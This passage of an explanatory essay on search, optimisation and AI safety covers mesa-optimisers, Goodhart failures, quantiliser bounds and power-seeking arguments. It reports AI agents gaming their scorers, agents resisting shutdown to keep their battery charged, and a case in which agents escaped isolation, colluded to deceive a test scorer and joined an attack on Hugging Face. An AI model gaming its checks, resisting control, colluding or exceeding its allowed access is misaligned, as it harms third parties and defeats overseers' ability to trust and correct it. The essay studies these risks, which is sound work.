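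Best-of-n usually scores the answer itself, without predicting what will happen when someone uses it. A process reward model predicts only whether the final answer will be right. A reasoning model can take a new goal from its prompt, but the same network interprets the goal, proposes the options and evaluates them.

More search can correct AlphaZero's evaluation errors because the extra simulations apply the exact rules and can reach positions that reveal those errors, although KataGo's losses show how slow this can be. In model-predictive control with a learned world model, a longer search evaluates more plans with the same model, so it may just find more of the model's mistakes.

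Of the systems in this table, model-predictive control comes closest to the ideal, but its successes so far have been in short physical tasks. Reasoning models match the ideal less closely but can do far more. The ideal agent also considers every possible action, whereas AlphaZero considers only legal moves, none of which affects the people running it. An agent that can run commands on a computer has a much wider range of actions to choose from.

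### Search as the definition of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

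Training is an optimiser under this definition, since it searches for network parameters that do well on an objective the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training might find a network that runs a search of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The programmers don't specify its internal objective, which is whatever worked during training.

Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn full reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about this kind of failure, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues an unintended objective. They also worry that developers could build a powerful optimiser without intending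 to.

A simple policy that heads for anything red would make the same mistake as the agent in the door example, so the mistake doesn't require internal search. Search would matter more if the new maze had obstacles the agent had never met, because an agent that plans could find a way around them, while a simple policy might get stuck. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

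AlphaZero as a whole is an optimiser in this sense, but its developers built the search. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a better candidate for a mesa-optimiser, because it learned to plan without a search program. They identified the agent's plans in their experiments, but not a separately stored objective.

### Staying near the training data

Millidge attributes the difference in risk to how far a system can depart from its past behaviour. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can choose actions unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized policy extends what worked in training, so developers can also influence it through the training data. Millidge expects such a policy to be more predictable and less prone to sudden jumps in ability. Its main risk is generalising wrongly to a new situation.

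The chess results partly support this, since the network that Mészáros and colleagues tested chose much worse moves in unfamiliar positions.

The argument is weaker for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the training data includes the agent's own trials, which can contain the same exploits that a planner would find. Removing those exploits from the data could be as hard as keeping a planner away from them. Critics also doubt that the predictability extends to new situations. Scaling laws forecast average performance on data similar to the training data, and such forecasts may be of little use for predicting performance in rare or unfamiliar cases. Millidge accepts that training an amortized policy could produce a network that plans internally.

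### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. Selection tries out options, evaluates each one and keeps the best. A bad option wastes only the time spent trying it. Control follows a single path through the world, and every decision along it affects the outcome. For example, a heat-seeking missile adjusts its course as it flies, but it can't fly several courses and pick the one that hits.

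A thermostat is a simple controller. Demski compares plants, which achieve complicated results without any obvious stored target, to very complex controllers. A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because it has only one game to play, but it selects each move after examining many.

A selector succeeds if it finds options that score highly in its model, while a controller succeeds only if the actual outcome is good. If a planner finds a shortcut that works in its world model but is impossible in reality, it has succeeded at selection but failed at control.

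Demski argues that a powerful controller could be badly misaligned without any internal search, though it would be less likely to plan a betrayal explicitly, for example by behaving well until its operators could no longer stop it. But Demski has no precise definition of the difference between selectors and controllers. One candidate is that selectors get perfect feedback on each option, but tree search in chess uses rough estimates. Another is that only a selector's final output matters, but natural selection doesn't fit because every organism along the way really lives or dies.

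Other critics dispute what counts as search. Some expect it to require a loop, although the proof that transformers can search graphs is evidence against this. Others complain that the term is too broad. Gradient descent searches over network parameters and a chess engine searches over moves, but neither searches over ways of changing the wider world.

The range of options probably matters more for safety than the search procedure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that work against the searcher's purpose. It describes four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the real goal, listed roughly in the order in which they appear as optimisation gets stronger:

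| Form | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours options whose scores are too high by chance |
| Causal | The system raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones |
| Adversarial | Something actively manipulates the measure |

The adversarial form is hard to observe when optimisation is weak, so a test with a small search budget could miss flaws in an objective that fails under a larger budget.

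### Can a built-in objective make a planner safe?

LeCun (2024) expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, and thinks people should welcome this. He has also claimed that his proposed architecture would be controllable, because the agent acts by searching for plans with a low cost and its designers define the cost. Part of the cost comes from a module that the agent can't alter. This module could include terms for physical damage, low battery, curiosity and the company of people, and a high cost for handling dangerous tools. A trainable critic predicts the cost that the module will assign to future situations.

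Steven Byrnes replies in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write the fixed module so that the agent cares about people or stays under their control. Some of LeCun's suggested terms could make control harder. For example, an agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from withholding power. Removing that term wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with almost any goal, such as designing a better solar cell, can pursue it more reliably if nobody can switch it off.

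LeCun has argued that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't need such a drive, since control over its situation would help the agent achieve other goals. The two disagree more about whether designers could write cost terms that reliably outweigh this incentive.

Byrnes then considers how a designer might build the social terms. People could label video frames by whether the humans in them seem happy or are praising the robot, and a network could learn to predict the labels. The designer would freeze this network so that the agent couldn't change it, and put it in the cost module. But the agent could still find inputs that fool the network. For example, it might discover that strange textures in a video get very high happiness scores, and spend its time making such videos.

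The critic can also cause the same problem. If it wrongly predicts a low cost for some unusual plan, a planner that considers enough plans will tend to find that one.

Experiments support this part of Byrnes's argument. Planners find impossible shortcuts in world models, and best-of-n finds answers that reward models score too highly. His prediction that a capable agent would resist human control is more speculative, since nobody has built LeCun's full architecture at that level of capability. Byrnes doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable, and he works on it himself. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture in response, but they are untested.

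### Is explicit search easier to control?

A search program leaves a record of the options it considered and the score of each. Its developers can limit the number of simulations, remove options, or ask a person to approve the chosen plan before the system acts. If the objective is wrong, they can change it without retraining. With a learned policy, any objective is spread through millions or billions of parameters, and the methods for finding it are still crude.

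These advantages shrink when the scorer is a large network. The record might then show that plan A scored 0.92 and plan B 0.87, but not why. V-JEPA 2-AC, for instance, measures the distance to its goal in a learned summary of the image, so reading its planning code doesn't show which images it treats as similar.

Search can also make a system more dangerous. A larger search budget makes the system more likely to find plans that exploit errors in its objective, and the operator can increase the budget without new training that might prompt another safety review. If the objective can be replaced, anyone who obtains the system can give it a harmful goal.

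*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that this flexibility is a source of risk. Suppose switching an agent off leaves one possible outcome, while leaving it on allows nine others. If a randomly chosen objective is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is better for nine objectives in ten. The paper extends this reasoning beyond perfect maximisers to other decision rules that can be redirected by changing a parameter. But developers don't choose objectives at random, so the result can't give the probability that a particular system will seek power.

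### Quantilisers

Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a design between copying a safe policy and maximising an objective. It starts with a base policy, such as a model of what people would do, and ranks that policy's actions by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base policy might take.

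Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central guarantee. If D(a) is the base policy's probability for action a, the quantiliser's probability is at most D(a)/q. So if the actions have hidden costs that are never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy

The guarantee holds whatever the hidden costs are, and the designer doesn't have to know which actions carry them.

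Best-of-n has a similar bound. Let F be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns the answer with probability

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

The base model gives an answer with probability F − F⁻. Best-of-n gives it with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which is at most n times as large because neither F nor F⁻ is above 1. The expected hidden cost of best-of-n is therefore also at most n times the base model's.

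Suppose a base policy chooses among four plans, one of which has a hidden cost.

| Plan | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky shortcut | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Clever plan | 9% | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary plan | 60% | 5 | 0 |
| Poor plan | 30% | 2 | 0 |

The four ways of choosing give these results:

| Method | Chance of the shortcut | Average score | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
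| Base policy | 1% | 4.4 | 10 |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 7.1 | 96 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 8.2 | 100 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

The quantiliser gets most of the available improvement in score and has a tenth of the maximiser's hidden cost. That is still ten times the base policy's hidden cost, the most the bound allows.

A limit on the average KL divergence, which many training methods use, is a weaker protection. A policy could put half its probability on an action that the base policy takes once in a million times, making that action 500,000 times as likely, with a divergence of only about 6.2 nats. The standard formula gives the same value for best-of-n when n is about 1,400, and best-of-n can't then make any answer more than about 1,400 times as likely.

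### What the bounds assume

Both bounds are relative to the base policy, so they provide little assurance of safety if that policy is already dangerous. A language model trained with reinforcement learning may have learned to exploit its scorer, and best-of-n could then make the exploit up to n times as common. Repeatedly training a model on its selected answers also weakens the guarantee. After five rounds of training to reproduce its best-of-16 answers, a model could be about a million times (16⁵) as likely to give a particular answer as it was originally.

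The bounds also apply to each choice separately, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses ten steps one at a time can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the quantiliser once to whole plans avoids this, but whole plans are harder to sample and score. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a related problem with repeated decisions, such as daily stock trades, where correlated choices can add up to something worse than any one of them.

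The guarantee on hidden losses also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. Suppose half of a base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden loss of 100. The base policy's hidden effects average zero, but a quantiliser that happens to select only harmful actions loses 100 every time. Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions, given a limit on the base policy's average hidden loss.

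| Possible hidden effects | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited losses, limited benefits | Quantiliser |
| Limited losses, unlimited benefits | Either full optimisation or pure imitation |
| Unlimited losses and benefits | Pure imitation |

*When to use quantilization* considers the last case the most realistic for a fully general autonomous agent, because its actions can have large and complex effects in both directions. Quantilisers seem better suited to limited tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have shown the system how to avoid the dangers its objective leaves out.

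Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, people demonstrated how to make a one-legged robot hop, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. The other two involved a car in a valley and a pinball game. In all three tasks, quantilisers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

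Theory had predicted the best results in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The experimental quantilisers were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal version. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a real quantiliser an open problem. Best-of-n is easy to run and gives nearly the same protection, provided the base model is safe.

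### Gaming a score without a search program

A policy can exploit its objective without searching at run time, so danger does not require explicit search. In Carey's experiments, a network trained by a standard model-free method to maximise forward lean made the agent lean forward and fall over instead of hopping. Another reinforcement learning agent, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, kept circling to collect the same boost instead of finishing the race. Both agents had tried many behaviours during training, which reinforced the ones that scored well, so neither policy had to discover the exploit at run time.

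Reasoning models have gamed their scoring in much more elaborate ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated one such case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated during a security test. Many had worked together to deceive the test's automated scorer, and about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

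METR describes agents that reasoned in text and used tools, and mentions no search program that ranked their options. However, the agents' trial and revision could itself be considered a search, and some evidence supports this view. The agents discussed several approaches and predicted how the scorer would react to them. They planned around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented, so they were acting on a prediction rather than on feedback from the scorer. They could also explore far more options by sharing their results than any one of them could alone.

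If this counts as search, danger may still require search, but knowing that no longer helps developers much. Every reasoning model can search in this sense, so leaving out a tree search or a separate scorer doesn't make a system safe. The robot that fell over is still a counterexample unless the search done by training also counts, in which case the claim covers every trained network.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains why training could produce harmful goals with or without run-time search. Training favours any pattern of thought that leads to high-scoring behaviour. One AI might want the reward itself, another might have a collection of habits that usually earn reward, and a third might pursue an unrelated long-term goal and score well because doing so helps it reach that goal. All three could behave alike in training, though the third would probably need to plan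 and the second might not.

A policy doesn't need search to repeat an exploit it learned in training, but it may need to compare options at run time to find a complicated new exploit in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers could test this by giving a reasoning model a flawed scorer unlike any in its training, then varying how much text it can write before it acts. If the model exploits the flaw only when it can write at length, the written search is probably responsible. If it still exploits the flaw with almost no text, it may be searching in its activations or generalising from exploits it learned in training.
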